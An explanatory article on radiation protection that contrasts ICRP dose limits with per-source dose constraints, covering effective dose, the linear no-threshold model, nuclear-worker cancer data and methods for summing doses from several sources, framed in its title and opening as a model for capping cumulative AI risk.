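# Radiation dose limits and per-source constraints as a model for capping cumulative AI risk

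## Radiation dose, cancer risk and the three rules of protection

Radiation protection is the set of rules that limit harm from ionising radiation. One person can be exposed to several sources, so doses that are each tolerable alone can add up to an intolerable risk. Artificial intelligence may pose a similar problem, because each developer may add a little to the probability of the same catastrophe while the public bears the total risk.

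Radiation rules cap the total dose a person may receive from all regulated sources (the dose limit) and set a lower cap on the planned dose from any single source (the dose constraint). Both caps rest on the assumptions that doses from different sources can be added together and that the total reflects the harm. Neither assumption is obvious, and the second is still disputed.

Most of the scheme comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity that the International Congress of Radiology created in 1928. Its current general recommendations, Publication 103, date from 2007 and bind nobody until a regulator adopts them. Virtually all national rules build on the ICRP's advice, but regulators choose which parts to adopt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, rewrote its standards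 in 1991 around the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, with some exceptions. By then the ICRP was advising a much lower yearly limit for workers, which the NRC declined to adopt. The NRC has never turned the 2007 recommendations into requirements either.

### One number for unlike exposures

An X-ray machine sends photons through the chest for a fraction of a second. Radon gas gives off alpha particles inside the lungs for as long as a person goes on breathing it. To put the two on one scale, the definitions collected in ICRP's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* start from the absorbed dose, which is the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray (Gy), and laboratories can measure it. Some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy, so the next step multiplies the absorbed dose by a weight for the kind of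 radiation. The last step multiplies each organ's result by a weight for that organ's share of the total harm from cancer and heritable disease, and adds up the organs:

E = Σ (organ weight) × Σ (radiation weight) × (absorbed dose)

E is the effective dose, in sieverts (Sv). The inner sum runs over kinds of radiation and the outer sum over organs. Gamma rays have a radiation weight of 1 and the organ weights add up to 1, so an even dose of gamma rays to the whole body has the same value in sieverts as in grays. Alpha particles have a radiation weight of 20, and the lungs have an organ weight of 0.12. One milligray of alpha radiation to the lungs alone counts as 1 × 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 millisieverts (mSv), the same as 2.4 milligrays of gamma rays to the whole body. American rules still use an older unit, the rem; 1 mSv is 100 millirem.

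Once every exposure has a value in sieverts, a regulator can add them. The ICRP's guidance, *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021), sets out the assumptions behind this addition. Risk must rise in proportion to dose, with no safe level. A low dose must do the same harm whether it comes at once or over years, and whether it comes from outside the body or from something swallowed or inhaled. When radioactive material stays in an adult's body, regulators also by convention count the whole dose it will deliver over the next 50 years in the year of intake.

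Effective dose is less accurate for individuals because it describes a reference person, averaged over the sexes, while real cancer risk varies with sex, population and age at exposure. Harrison and colleagues therefore treat it as only an approximate indicator of possible risk. They also warn against multiplying very small doses by very large populations to estimate the number of cancers, because the uncertainties overwhelm the result. Losing some accuracy about individuals is reasonable in a system of limits, since a limit has to be the same for everyone to be workable.

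### Why the shape of the risk curve matters

Radiation harms people in two ways, and the rules treat them differently. High doses kill cells and damage tissue, as in a radiation burn. This happens only above a threshold, so a regulator can set a limit some way below it and be confident that nobody who stays within the limit will be injured. Cancer starts from a mutation, and the dose affects the probability of the disease but not its severity. The ICRP's stated aim is to prevent tissue damage altogether and to reduce the risk of cancer as far as is reasonably achievable. A rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would stop listing cataracts as a threshold effect, because recent research suggests that they may also be a matter of chance.

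Regulators estimate cancer risk from radiation with the linear no-threshold model (LNT). Under this model, the added risk is proportional to the dose down to a dose of zero.

Suppose two plants each give a resident 1 mSv a year. On the linear model each adds the same small risk, the two together add twice that, and neither plant's contribution depends on whether the other exists. Now suppose instead that risk rose with the square of the dose. The two plants together would do four times the harm of one, and there would be no clean answer to the question of how much of it belonged to which. With a threshold, each plant might be harmless alone and the pair harmful together. A straight line through zero avoids all of this. It makes adding doses the same thing as adding risks, and it lets a regulator put a figure on one source's contribution without knowing what the others are doing. (Strictly,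 two independent chances p and q combine to p + q − pq, but when both are well under 1% the last term is too small to matter.)

So the linear model is more than a summary of cancer data. The arithmetic of the whole system leans on it.

### The evidence from nuclear workers

Current risk figures come mainly from data on survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received their doses in an instant. Among them, deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues) rise in proportion to dose at doses of about 100 mGy and above. At lower doses, according to Publication 103 as quoted by the NRC, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide whatever effect there may be. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancer in any case, so a very small increase is hard to detect.

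Nuclear workers offer a more direct test because they receive small doses over many years and wear badges that record them. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) pools their records from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its latest major update, *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud et al., 2023), covers 309,932 workers followed for an average of about 35 years. Of these, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The researchers compared workers of the same country, age, sex, birth decade, job class and length of employment to see how the death rate changed with each worker's total dose, leaving out the most recent ten years of exposure.

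The rate of death from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. The average dose among workers with any recorded exposure was far lower, about 21 mGy, at which the fitted line implies a death rate roughly 1% higher. The study needed 300,000 people to detect an effect that small.

Richardson and colleagues then refitted the line to narrower groups:

| Workers or doses included | Rise in solid cancer death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
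|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| Doses up to 200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| Doses up to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| Doses up to 50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| Doses up to 20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |
| Hired before 1958 | 20% | −7% to 49% |
| Hired in 1958 or later | 122% | 74% to 172% |

The association holds down to 50 mGy. Below 20 mGy, the interval is so wide that the data are compatible with a large harm, no effect, or a benefit.

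The study had no record of who smoked. If heavy smokers had also received the higher doses, the result would come mainly from lung cancer. But excluding lung cancer lowered the estimate only to 46%. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low doses of radiation are not known to cause, also showed little relation to dose. Both checks are indirect, but they suggest that smoking does not explain most of the result.

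Radiation protection has often assumed that a dose spread over years does less harm than the same dose all at once. Richardson and colleagues found no sign of this. Their slope was somewhat steeper than the 32% per sievert found in male bomb survivors who were aged 20 to 60 at the time, though the two are statistically compatible. Other workforces give lower figures. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) reports a rise of 28% per sievert for all cancers except leukaemia among 167,003 British workers, many of whom are also in INWORKS. At Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals, the slope was a quarter to a third as steep as in INWORKS, but doses there were high and the early records are poor.

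The steeper slope at low doses may be real. It may also come from bad measurements in the early years, or from only healthy people staying in a job long enough to build up a large dose. The British government's guidance page *INWORKS2*, updated in April 2026, gives both explanations and concludes that it is premature to abandon the straight line.

Other critics think the line overstates the danger. A December 2024 review, *Population Studies and Molecular Mechanisms of Human Radioadaptive Capabilities*, argues that much of the laboratory work cited for harm at low doses shows only changes in markers such as DNA breaks, which cells may also produce during normal gene regulation. Some go further and hold that low doses are beneficial, a view called hormesis. The population evidence for this is weak, even as its sympathisers present it. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical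 Evidence of Radiation Hormesis*, a 2018 review, concedes that regions with high natural radiation tend to lie at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. It also describes Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, where an early report found remarkably little lung cancer. Six years later, researchers grouped the inhabitants by the radon level in their homes and found no difference in cancer deaths.

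In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the linear model. The agency looked for a replacement and reported that no alternative with consensus support was ready for use in regulation. It also cited a 2020 analysis that put any threshold at no more than 10 mSv. It therefore kept a linear model, but proposed dropping the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

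The worker data seem to make a high threshold unlikely, but they leave the exact shape of the dose-response curve open. The linear model could be wrong in two ways, with opposite consequences for adding up sources. If the curve is steepest near zero, the first few millisieverts do more harm than the standard figures imply, and adding separate estimates for each source overstates the total harm. If there is a threshold, sources that look harmless individually could be harmful together.

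### From millisieverts to a lifetime risk

If risk rises in a straight line with dose, the added risk is the dose multiplied by a coefficient. The usual coefficient for fatal cancer is about 5% per sievert. A person who receives 1 mSv every year for 70 years accumulates 70 mSv, or 0.07 Sv. This adds 0.07 × 5% = 0.35 percentage points to their lifetime risk, or about one extra cancer death for every 286 people exposed in this way.

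The NRC gives the same figure in its 2026 proposal, for 100 millirem a year over 70 years, and compares it with an average lifetime risk of dying from cancer of 20%. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reports this as a rise from 20% to 20.35%. The relative increase is 1.75%. The NRC's figure does not independently confirm the calculation above, because the agency multiplied the same dose by the same coefficient.

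The 0.35-point estimate is uncertain because the whole 70 mSv lies in the disputed range below 100 mGy. The NRC calls the coefficient likely conservative, meaning that it probably overstates the risk. The INWORKS slope suggests that the coefficient is too low. A rise of 52% per gray on a baseline of 20% comes to about 10 percentage points per sievert, twice the standard coefficient. This calculation is rough, because the workers were adults and mostly men, and because a death rate is not a lifetime risk. The true figure could be 0.7 points, or it could be close to zero. The error in the dose estimate is more predictable. Operators calculate doses for a hypothetical person with unusually high exposure, so the average neighbour of a plant receives less.

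### Three rules and three situations

The ICRP's system has three rules, which the ICRP calls principles. Justification requires any decision that changes people's exposure to do more good than harm. Optimisation requires the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses to be kept as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and societal factors. The application of dose limits requires each person's total dose from regulated sources to stay under a fixed cap. The cap applies only to activities that have already been justified, so a source that does no good is unacceptable even if the dose from it is small.

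Which rules apply depends on the type of situation. In a planned situation, such as a new reactor, someone deliberately introduces a source and can predict the exposures. In an existing situation, such as radon in houses or land contaminated by past operations, the radiation is already there when the authorities decide what to do about it. An emergency is an unexpected event that may call for urgent action. Justification and optimisation apply in all three, but dose limits apply only in planned situations and exclude the doses patients receive in their own medical care.

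The cap on a person's total dose therefore applies to only a selected part of it. Pappas puts the average American's dose at about 6.2 mSv a year from natural and human-made sources combined, and the public limit of 1 mSv does not cover most of this.

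## The dose limit and the dose constraint

A dose limit caps the total dose a person receives from all regulated sources, and it applies only in planned situations. In Publication 103, the ICRP recommends limits of 1 mSv a year for members of the public and 20 mSv a year for workers. The worker limit is an average over five years, so a worker may receive up to 100 mSv in that period, but no more than 50 mSv in any single year. A worker who received 50 mSv in each of the first two years could receive none in the next three. The public limit also allows averaging over five years, but only in special circumstances.

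Effective dose can be low even when one small part of the body receives a heavy dose. The skin has an organ weight of 0.01, so 2,000 mSv to the skin alone comes to an effective dose of 20 mSv, which is within a worker's limit. The ICRP therefore sets separate limits for the skin, the hands and feet, and the lens of the eye to prevent tissue damage. A worker's skin may receive 500 mSv a year. The limit for the lens of a worker's eye was 150 mSv a year in 2007, when a task group was already reviewing it. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, a page of the ICRP's online reference work, now gives an average of 20 mSv a year.

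### What the limit leaves out

The limits exclude several kinds of dose. They apply only to doses above the normal local level of natural background radiation. They also exclude patients' doses, because a cap could force a doctor to abandon a scan or cut short a course of radiotherapy, and so do the patient more harm than good. The ICRP relies instead on doctors to justify each procedure. The public limit also generally doesn't apply to people who look after a patient at home after treatment with radioactive material, provided they understand the exposure they are accepting.

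The remaining exception, for emergencies, is narrow. Informed volunteers may exceed the normal limits to save lives or prevent a catastrophe, but crews who later clean up and rebuild are subject to the normal limits for workers.

Once a worker has declared a pregnancy, the embryo or fetus should receive no more than about 1 mSv over the rest of the term. The yearly limit for a member of the public is also 1 mSv, while the mother's own limit is twenty times higher.

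### A number that biology cannot supply

If every dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, there is no safe threshold, and biology alone cannot determine where the limit should be. The ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991), usually called Publication 60, state that the framework has to include social judgements as well as scientific ones, because it aims to protect people without unduly restricting activities that benefit them.

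A dose limit reflects a judgement about what risk people can tolerate. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Schneider, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that regulators must ask about any exposure. They use the dose limit to decide whether the risk is tolerable, and optimisation to decide whether the dose is as low as anyone can reasonably make it. A tolerable risk need not be welcome, and a plant that keeps its neighbours' doses just under the limit may still fail on the second question.

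The usual risk coefficient is 5% per sievert, which Publication 60 lowers to 4% for adult workers. At these rates, one year at the public limit adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from cancer, and one year at a worker's limit adds a 1 in 1,250 chance. A worker who received 20 mSv every year from the age of 18 to 65 would accumulate 940 mSv, which would add about 3.8 percentage points to their lifetime risk. A lifetime at the public limit adds about 0.35 percentage points.

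So the scheme allows a worker roughly ten times as much lifetime risk as a neighbour. In the 1960s, when the yearly limit for workers was ten times the limit for the public rather than today's twenty, the ICRP justified the difference by noting that the public includes children, and that its members do not choose their exposure, are not selected, supervised or monitored, and already face the risks of their own jobs. Apart from the point about children, these reasons concern consent, oversight and existing burdens rather than biology.

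*The Evolution of the System of Radiological Protection*, an ICRP memorandum written around 2003 by its then chairman, Roger Clarke, lists the grounds for each of the ICRP's numbers. The public limit rests on the yearly risk of death and a comparison with natural background radiation. Background averages 2.4 mSv a year worldwide and varies at least tenfold from place to place, so 1 mSv is well within the differences that people accept when they move house. The memorandum cautions that the existence of background radiation does not justify adding to it, so the comparison shows only that an extra dose is small by ordinary standards.

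The ICRP's limit for the public was 5 mSv a year in the 1960s and was still 5 mSv in its 1977 recommendations. In 1985, a statement from the ICRP's meeting in Paris made 1 mSv the principal limit and allowed 5 mSv only in some years. Publication 60 kept the 1 mSv limit five years later. *Justification of dose limits* (2022), a history of the arguments for the limits over some 90 years, attributes the changes largely to new findings about radiation, and partly to changing ethical views. Publication 60 also raised the estimate of cancer risk about fourfold, from 1.25% per sievert in 1977 to 5%, but this came after the 1985 cut and so cannot by itself explain it. At the old estimate, 5 mSv carried a risk of about 6 in 100,000, and 1 mSv about 1 in 100,000. At the new estimate, 1 mSv carries a risk of 5 in 100,000, so the risk at the limit has hardly changed since 1977, even though the limit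 has fallen by four fifths.

The limit for workers, however, fell from 50 mSv to an average of 20 mSv a year. It fell by a smaller factor than the estimated risk per unit of dose had risen, so the ICRP ended up tolerating a slightly higher yearly risk for workers than its 1977 figures had implied. New science can therefore prompt a change in the limits without fully determining the new values.

Publication 103 kept the 1990 limits. The estimated harm per sievert had fallen slightly by 2007, but the ICRP considered the difference of no practical significance. It also accepted that another society might weigh the risks differently. But if a country wants to protect its most exposed people more strictly, the ICRP prefers that it use the constraints on individual sources rather than a different limit.

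### A bound on the source

A dose constraint is an upper bound on the dose that a single planned source may be expected to give any individual. Planners choose it before they decide how to build or run the source, and it is always lower than the dose limit.

Suppose a company is designing a plant under a constraint of 0.3 mSv a year, and its engineers have four designs that would give the most exposed neighbours 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.04 mSv. The constraint rules out the 0.5 mSv design before anyone compares costs, and the choice among the other three is left to optimisation. If going from 0.25 to 0.1 mSv is cheap but going from 0.1 to 0.04 is ruinously expensive, optimisation will probably settle on 0.1, and that becomes the dose the plant is expected to deliver. A company that built the 0.25 mSv design just because it met the constraint would have misunderstood the rule, since the ICRP says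 explicitly that treating a constraint as a target is not enough.

When a dose exceeds the constraint, the operator and the regulator should establish whether protection was optimised, whether further steps would bring the dose down to an acceptable level, and whether the constraint itself was set correctly. It would be odd to ask the last question about a limit, but a constraint is a planner's estimate of what a well-run source of that kind can achieve, and the estimate may be wrong.

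The ICRP insists that constraints are not "prescriptive regulatory limits", partly because they apply to forecast doses. If a forecast is too high, the remedy is to change the plan before anyone receives a dose. Regulators also need to be free to set different constraints for different sources, because a single legal value would be either too lax for the cleaner technologies or impossible for the others to meet.

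On the linear model, risk rises in proportion to dose, so neither the constraint nor the dose limit separates safe doses from dangerous ones. A dose of 0.31 mSv, for example, carries about 3% more risk than a dose of 0.30 mSv. The dose limit of 1 mSv is the most that society has decided to allow.

The usual maximum for the public is 0.3 mSv a year from one source. This figure comes from a 1997 ICRP publication on radioactive waste and is one eighth of average natural background. Clarke's memorandum describes its basis as qualitative. Seventy years at that level would add about 0.1 percentage points (roughly 1 in 950) to a person's risk of fatal cancer. For sources that release long-lived radioactive material, the ICRP recommended a lower constraint of 0.1 mSv.

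Workers' constraints vary more, and often the employer sets them. A company that has run reactors for decades knows what doses a well-managed refuelling produces and can base its constraint on them. A small firm with one industrial X-ray machine may need a regulator or an expert body to suggest one.

The ICRP sorts constraints into bands by how the exposed person benefits, as a guide for cases it has not dealt with. The constraint should be 1 mSv or less where society benefits but the people exposed get little or nothing for themselves, as with neighbours of a nuclear plant. It can be up to 20 mSv where the people exposed usually do benefit, as workers and patients' carers do. A higher band, from 20 to 100 mSv, is mainly for emergencies, where the ICRP calls the corresponding number a reference level because no one can plan the exposure in advance.

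The bands roughly follow the principle that the less a person benefits from a source, the lower the dose it may give them.

### The argument from fairness

Why have a second bound at all, when everyone already has a limit? The ICRP gave its reason in Publication 60, and Publication 103 repeats the passage and endorses it. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Most methods of optimisation compare options by their benefits and harms to society and to the exposed population as a whole.
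2. The benefits and the harms are unlikely to fall on people in the same proportions.
3. So the option with the best total may give some people a much larger dose than the average.
4. That would be unfair, and a system of protection should limit the unfairness.
5. A cap on the dose from the source to any individual, applied while planners are still choosing between options, limits it.

The first three steps are sound, and a repair job inside a reactor building shows how they work. A team of four specialists could finish the job with a dose of 12 mSv each, for a total, called the collective dose, of 48 mSv. If the manager instead rotated twenty workers through the job, each would receive only 3 mSv, but every newcomer would spend time getting in and finding the right valve, so the collective dose would be 60 mSv. If the two plans cost the same, a manager who looks only at the collective dose,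 which does not reflect how the dose is divided among workers, will send in the four specialists.

A constraint of 10 mSv for the job would rule out the small team and raise the workforce's total dose by 12 mSv. On the linear model, that increase means about one additional cancer death for every 2,000 such jobs. Here the constraint distributes the risk more fairly but slightly increases the total harm to health. In other cases, such as adding shielding, fairness costs only money.

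The fourth step is therefore open to dispute, because someone who cares only about the number of deaths has no reason to rotate the workers. The ICRP treats large inequalities between individuals as worth avoiding in their own right, without trying to refute that position. Most people would probably agree with the ICRP, particularly when the four specialists have had no say.

A different objection to the fifth step is that a cap is not the only way to bring fairness into the calculation. In two publications of the 1980s, the ICRP suggested that planners put a higher price on each unit of collective dose as the dose to the individual rose. If every millisievert above the first five counted double in the repair job, the small team would score 76 and the rotation 60, so planners would choose the fairer plan without any cap. This method is more flexible than a cap because it can still let a very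 large saving justify an unequal outcome, but a cap is far easier to check. According to the ICRP memorandum, countries essentially never adopted the method.

The dose constraint is also a slightly odd tool for reducing inequality, because it limits the gap between individuals only by capping the highest dose. Under a constraint of 0.3 mSv, a plant that gave one family 0.29 mSv and everyone else nothing would pass, while a plant that gave everyone in town 0.31 mSv would fail, even though their doses were equal. The ICRP may have noticed this problem. Its current definition, on the ICRPaedia page *Dose constraint* (2019), adds that the value should take account of how doses are distributed among individuals, to identify those that deserve attention.

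The five steps show that optimisation needs a cap on individual doses, but not why the dose limit, which is already such a cap, isn't enough. Clarke's memorandum gives the reason. Before 1990, the limit served this purpose. Publication 60 then redefined it as the boundary above which a risk is unacceptable, and a level just short of unacceptable is a poor standard of fairness. In the repair job, 12 mSv each is comfortably inside the workers' yearly limit, so the limit would have allowed the unequal plan. The ICRP therefore needed a lower cap to keep optimisation fair.

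### Room for other sources

Another reason to cap each source, which people often confuse with the previous one, is that a person's limit covers all regulated sources together. If one plant gives a neighbour 0.9 mSv, a second plant can add only 0.1 mSv before the neighbour reaches the 1 mSv limit. Under a constraint of 0.3 mSv per source, three sources can each give the full amount for a total of 0.9 mSv, but a fourth doing the same would exceed the limit.

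In the 1960s, before it used the word "constraint", the ICRP advised that no single type of exposure should take up a disproportionate share of the dose allowed for the population as a whole. For workers, Publication 103 still states that employers should set the constraint so that the dose limit is not exceeded.

A constraint can be needed for fairness between individuals or to leave room for other sources, and either reason can apply without the other. If a country had only one nuclear plant, it would not need to leave room for others, but the plant could still expose a few neighbours to most of its dose, so a constraint would be needed for fairness. If a country had ten plants whose discharges mixed so thoroughly that everyone received the same dose from each, there would be no unfairness between individuals to correct. Yet at 0.2 mSv from each plant, everyone would receive 2 mSv, twice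 the limit.

The reasons also lead to different numbers. A constraint meant to leave room for other sources should depend on how many of them can reach the same person, and should tighten as more open. If the aim is fairness, the constraint should depend on how much more exposed the most exposed people are than the rest, regardless of how many other plants there are. The 0.3 mSv figure does not show which reason lies behind it. The memorandum does not derive it as a third of the limit, although it looks like one.

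*Dose constraints* (2011), a study of worker protection by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), shows how easily the reasons for constraints are confused. It says the constraint in Publication 60 is meant to ensure that doses stay within the limits, but its conclusions describe constraints as a way to distribute doses equitably among employees. Both purposes are reasonable, but the passage in which Publication 60 argues for constraints is about inequity.

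### Adding up people and protecting each one

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether a benefit to many can justify a harm to a few. A strict utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and losses and picks the option with the best total. Others hold that each person has a claim against being put at risk for other people's convenience, and that no total can override it. Taken strictly, neither view is much use to a regulator. The utilitarian would let a power plant expose its neighbours to almost any dose if enough customers wanted the electricity. The defender of individual claims would have to ban the plant, because on the linear model even a tiny dose imposes some risk on someone who never agreed to it.

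Radiation protection considers both total and individual effects, but at different stages. Justification depends on the total benefits and harms, so an activity can be justified even if it leaves some individuals worse off. The dose limit and the dose constraint then protect individuals regardless of the total. Optimisation weighs totals again, but only among the options that meet the limit and the constraint.

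The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes the relation between individual protection and collective optimisation one of the two subjects of *Ethics and radiation protection*. He thinks philosophers have much to learn from practitioners, who have found workable answers to problems that may have no solution in principle. That seems right. Under the scheme, welfare is decisive at one stage and individual claims at another, so people who disagree about ethics can use the same procedure, but this does not show that welfare and individual claims are ultimately compatible.

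The ethical disagreement then becomes a dispute about numbers, such as whether the limit should be 5 mSv or 1 mSv. Someone has to decide how large a risk a person must bear for the general good, and because there is no biological threshold below which radiation is harmless, there is no obvious place to set the limit. A high enough limit leaves only the utilitarian part of the system in effect, while a low enough one prevents anything from operating.

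The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection* (2001) lists equity versus efficiency and individual rights versus benefits to society as separate ethical issues. This distinction fits the dose limit and the dose constraint quite well. A limit resembles a right because it gives every person the same protection against all regulated sources, without comparing one person with another. The 1990 case for a constraint is about equity because it starts from the fact that some people receive much higher doses than others from the same source.

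For most of its history the ICRP left this reasoning implicit. Earlier publications had rarely discussed the ethical foundations explicitly, according to the notice ICRP's *Publication 138, Ethical Foundations of the System of Radiological Protection, Now Available* (2018). Publication 138, the ICRP's first full treatment of the subject, looks back at earlier work and describes the values the ICRP had relied on, intentionally or not.

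A cap on each person's dose from each source can miss a harm that is large only because very many people share it. The ICRP has at times suggested otherwise, and Clarke states in his memorandum that if individuals are sufficiently protected from a source, society is too. On the linear model this does not follow. A source that gave 0.01 mSv a year to each of 100 million people would satisfy any constraint, yet the standard coefficient implies 50 deaths a year. Those deaths may not be real, since the ICRP's own guidance warns against this kind of multiplication. But Clarke also concedes that limits on collective dose once served to stop long-lived radioactive material from building up around the world, and that something similar might have to return if nuclear power expanded greatly.

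### How the constraint lost and regained its place

Before 1990 the ICRP spoke of "upper bounds" on the dose from a source. In 1990, Publication 60 renamed them dose constraints and made them an integral part of optimisation. As international bodies and the European Union turned its recommendations into safety standards during the 1990s, the drafters found that they disagreed about what a constraint was. NEA's *Considerations on the Concept of Dose Constraint*, by a joint group of experts from the agency and the European Commission, reports that the idea was "far from enjoying full understanding" among both regulators and the people who ran the sources.

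The ICRP came to the same view. Clarke acknowledged in his memorandum that the ICRP had not explained the constraint clearly, that people had not understood it, and that few countries had put it into practice. The ICRP counted nearly 30 values in ten publications that worked as constraints of some kind, and six different ways of justifying them. It had also tried a new name, "protective action level", but the name caused concern and people did not understand it either.

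Clarke's remedy was to make the constraint central. Every source would have one, whether or not the situation was planned, and optimisation would follow. The separate dose limits for workers and the public would become part of a revised set of constraints.

The ICRP's consultation draft, *2005 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, described the constraint as the "most fundamental level of protection". Meeting it would be obligatory, and falling short would count as a failure. A companion draft on optimisation also made restrictions on individual dose the primary requirement, with optimisation as their complement. The dose limits remained, but only for normal situations.

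The draft cut the list of maximum constraints to three: 100 mSv for emergencies, 20 mSv for people who benefit from the exposure and receive training and monitoring, and 1 mSv for those who do not. A floor of 0.01 mSv applied to all three. This was much simpler, but the maximum for the public now equalled the dose limit, so a regulator who adopted it unchanged would have let one plant use up a nearby resident's whole allowance. The ICRP expected national values to be lower, though probably not by as much as a factor of ten. *Dose constraints, What are they now?* (2005), a commentary on the draft, welcomed the use of a single concept for all situations. It also pointed out that much would depend on the values regulators chose, especially in normal situations, where dose limits applied as well.

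By the time the final text appeared in 2007, the ICRP had retreated from its earlier position. Constraints were again part of optimisation, applied only to planned situations and had to be below the limit. Emergencies and existing situations had reference levels instead. The ICRP replaced the sentence about obligation with the warning that constraints are not regulatory limits. The source-by-source approach still influenced the final text, in which the ICRP calls optimisation below a constraint or reference level the most effective tool for protection in any situation. But the limit remained separate and had stronger legal standing.

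Four years later, the NEA study found that there was still no common understanding, despite long discussion. Nuclear operators feared that a constraint would become an additional limit on top of already strict rules. They also worried that it might create a new "standard of care", a level of protection by which others would judge an employer even though no regulation required it. One of the study's headings is a question about whether the difference between a constraint and a limit is only linguistic.

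The study's own findings suggest that it is more than that. Most operators had something like a constraint, but they used it mainly after the work was done, to identify jobs that had produced higher doses than planned. European countries disagreed on whether a number set for planning should be used this way at all. The operators' fear has come true in some countries, where a regulator can enforce a constraint.

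The limits themselves are now under review. The task group to which Schneider and colleagues belong is revising what the ICRP means by a tolerable risk, and the summary of an April 2026 committee meeting by the ICRP (2026) mentions a Working Party on Dose Limits alongside a group planning the next general recommendations. Until those appear, the 2007 definitions stand:

| | Dose limit | Dose constraint |
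|---|---|---|
| Object | One person's total dose from all regulated sources in planned situations | The dose from one source to any individual |
| Timing | Applies to the doses people receive, year by year | Planners set it in advance and compare it with forecast doses |
| Legal force | Binding in most countries | None intended by the ICRP, though some regulators enforce similar values |
| Response to a breach | Breaks the regulations in most countries | A review of the protection, of possible further steps and of the constraint itself |

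## Adding the doses from many sources

Enforcing every dose constraint does not guarantee that people stay under the dose limit. Someone who receives 0.3 mSv a year from each of three plants is under the public limit of 1 mSv, but a fourth such plant would raise their total to 1.2 mSv, even if every plant meets its constraint.

For n sources, the constraint and a person's total dose are related like this:

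highest total for any one person ≤ sum of the highest doses from each source ≤ n × constraint

With enough sources, the right-hand side exceeds the limit, but the left-hand side is usually much smaller than the middle. The person who gets the highest dose from one plant tends to live beside it and gets little from another plant fifty kilometres away, so each plant's maximum dose goes to a different person. Constraints can protect people from the combined dose only to the extent that this is true.

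### The assumption of a dominant source

In Publication 103, the ICRP acknowledges that someone could call constraints insufficient where there are several sources. It answers that it "presumes that there will generally be a dominant source", and that a well-chosen constraint on that source protects people adequately. Its table of constraint bands relies on the same assumption, since the examples are for "single dominant sources". The passage stating this presumption offers no data for it. It does give a practical reason for wanting the presumption to be true, which is that regulators can rarely assess a person's total dose from all sources and have to approximate it.

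A constraint of 0.3 mSv per source keeps someone's total dose within 1 mSv as long as the strongest source supplies at least 30% of that total. If the strongest source's share is s, the total can be at most 0.3/s mSv. Four equal sources supply only 25% each, which is why the fourth plant pushes the total over the limit. Under a looser constraint, the strongest source has to supply a larger share. At 0.5 mSv it has to supply at least half the total, and at 1 mSv, the top of the ICRP's lowest band, it has to be the only source.

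Distance often makes one source this dominant. Direct radiation from a building weakens quickly as one moves away. Discharges to the air also stay fairly local: according to the German Commission on Radiological Protection's *Implementation of the dose limit for members of the public* (2015), they add noticeably to contamination from other plants only within several kilometres. Rivers, however, carry radioactive material a long way, so an angler downstream may catch fish that several plants have contaminated. The presumption is weakest for rivers and wherever similar sources stand close together.

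Sources of radioactivity overlap on the coast of Cumbria in north-west England. The Sellafield nuclear site discharges into the sea, and a former phosphate plant near Whitehaven left behind naturally radioactive material, including polonium-210. The *RIFE 30 Technical Summary, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2024* explains that British regulators consider the two contributions together because both affect the same area. According to Sellafield Ltd's *Environmental Performance Review 2025 26* (2026), most of the radioactivity in the regulators' assessment comes from sources other than the nuclear site.

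The ICRP's presumption may well hold in Cumbria, but the dominant source there is not the largest site. A constraint would do little about the phosphate plant's residues, because constraints apply to the plans for a source and that plant has already closed.

### How Germany proposed to calculate the sum

Article 12 of the European Union's radiation safety directive (2013/59/Euratom) applies the 1 mSv limit to the sum of a person's yearly doses from all authorised practices, meaning all activities that need a licence or a notification to the authorities. In January 2014 the German environment ministry asked its expert advisers, the German Commission on Radiological Protection, how to calculate that sum.

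The commission's formula is simple. For each source i, the regulator adds the dose from radiation outside the body, the dose from breathing radioactive material in and the dose from eating or drinking it, and then adds up the sources:

E(i) = E(external, i) + E(inhaled, i) + E(swallowed, i)

E(total) = Σ E(i), at the place where E(total) is highest

The commission warns that the worst place for several sources together may not be the worst place for any one of them. Suppose two plants stand a kilometre apart. The nearest neighbour of each gets 0.25 mSv from the closer plant and 0.05 mSv from the other, or 0.30 mSv in all. A house halfway between the plants gets 0.20 mSv from each, or 0.40 mSv in all, and an inspector who visited only the nearest neighbours would miss it. The commission treats each location as an area 50 or 100 metres in radius, since people move about.

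**The representative person.** The dose at that place depends on who lives there and how they live. The commission uses the ICRP's representative person, a modelled individual who represents the more highly exposed members of the public. This person lives in the dwelling nearest the source, eats average amounts, and spends as much time as is realistic in the more exposed places. The commission would do the calculation for a one-year-old, a ten-year-old and an adult. Where the regulator calculates a distribution of doses, the representative person sits at the 95th percentile, so about one person in twenty may receive more. The directive also excludes people with extreme or rare habits. This check therefore leaves out some people, even though the 1 mSv limit legally applies to everyone.

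The commission prefers that regulators use an invented person for this role rather than look for a real one. Real people may have unusual habits that distort the estimate, and in France, people the authorities identified for the role suffered stigma.

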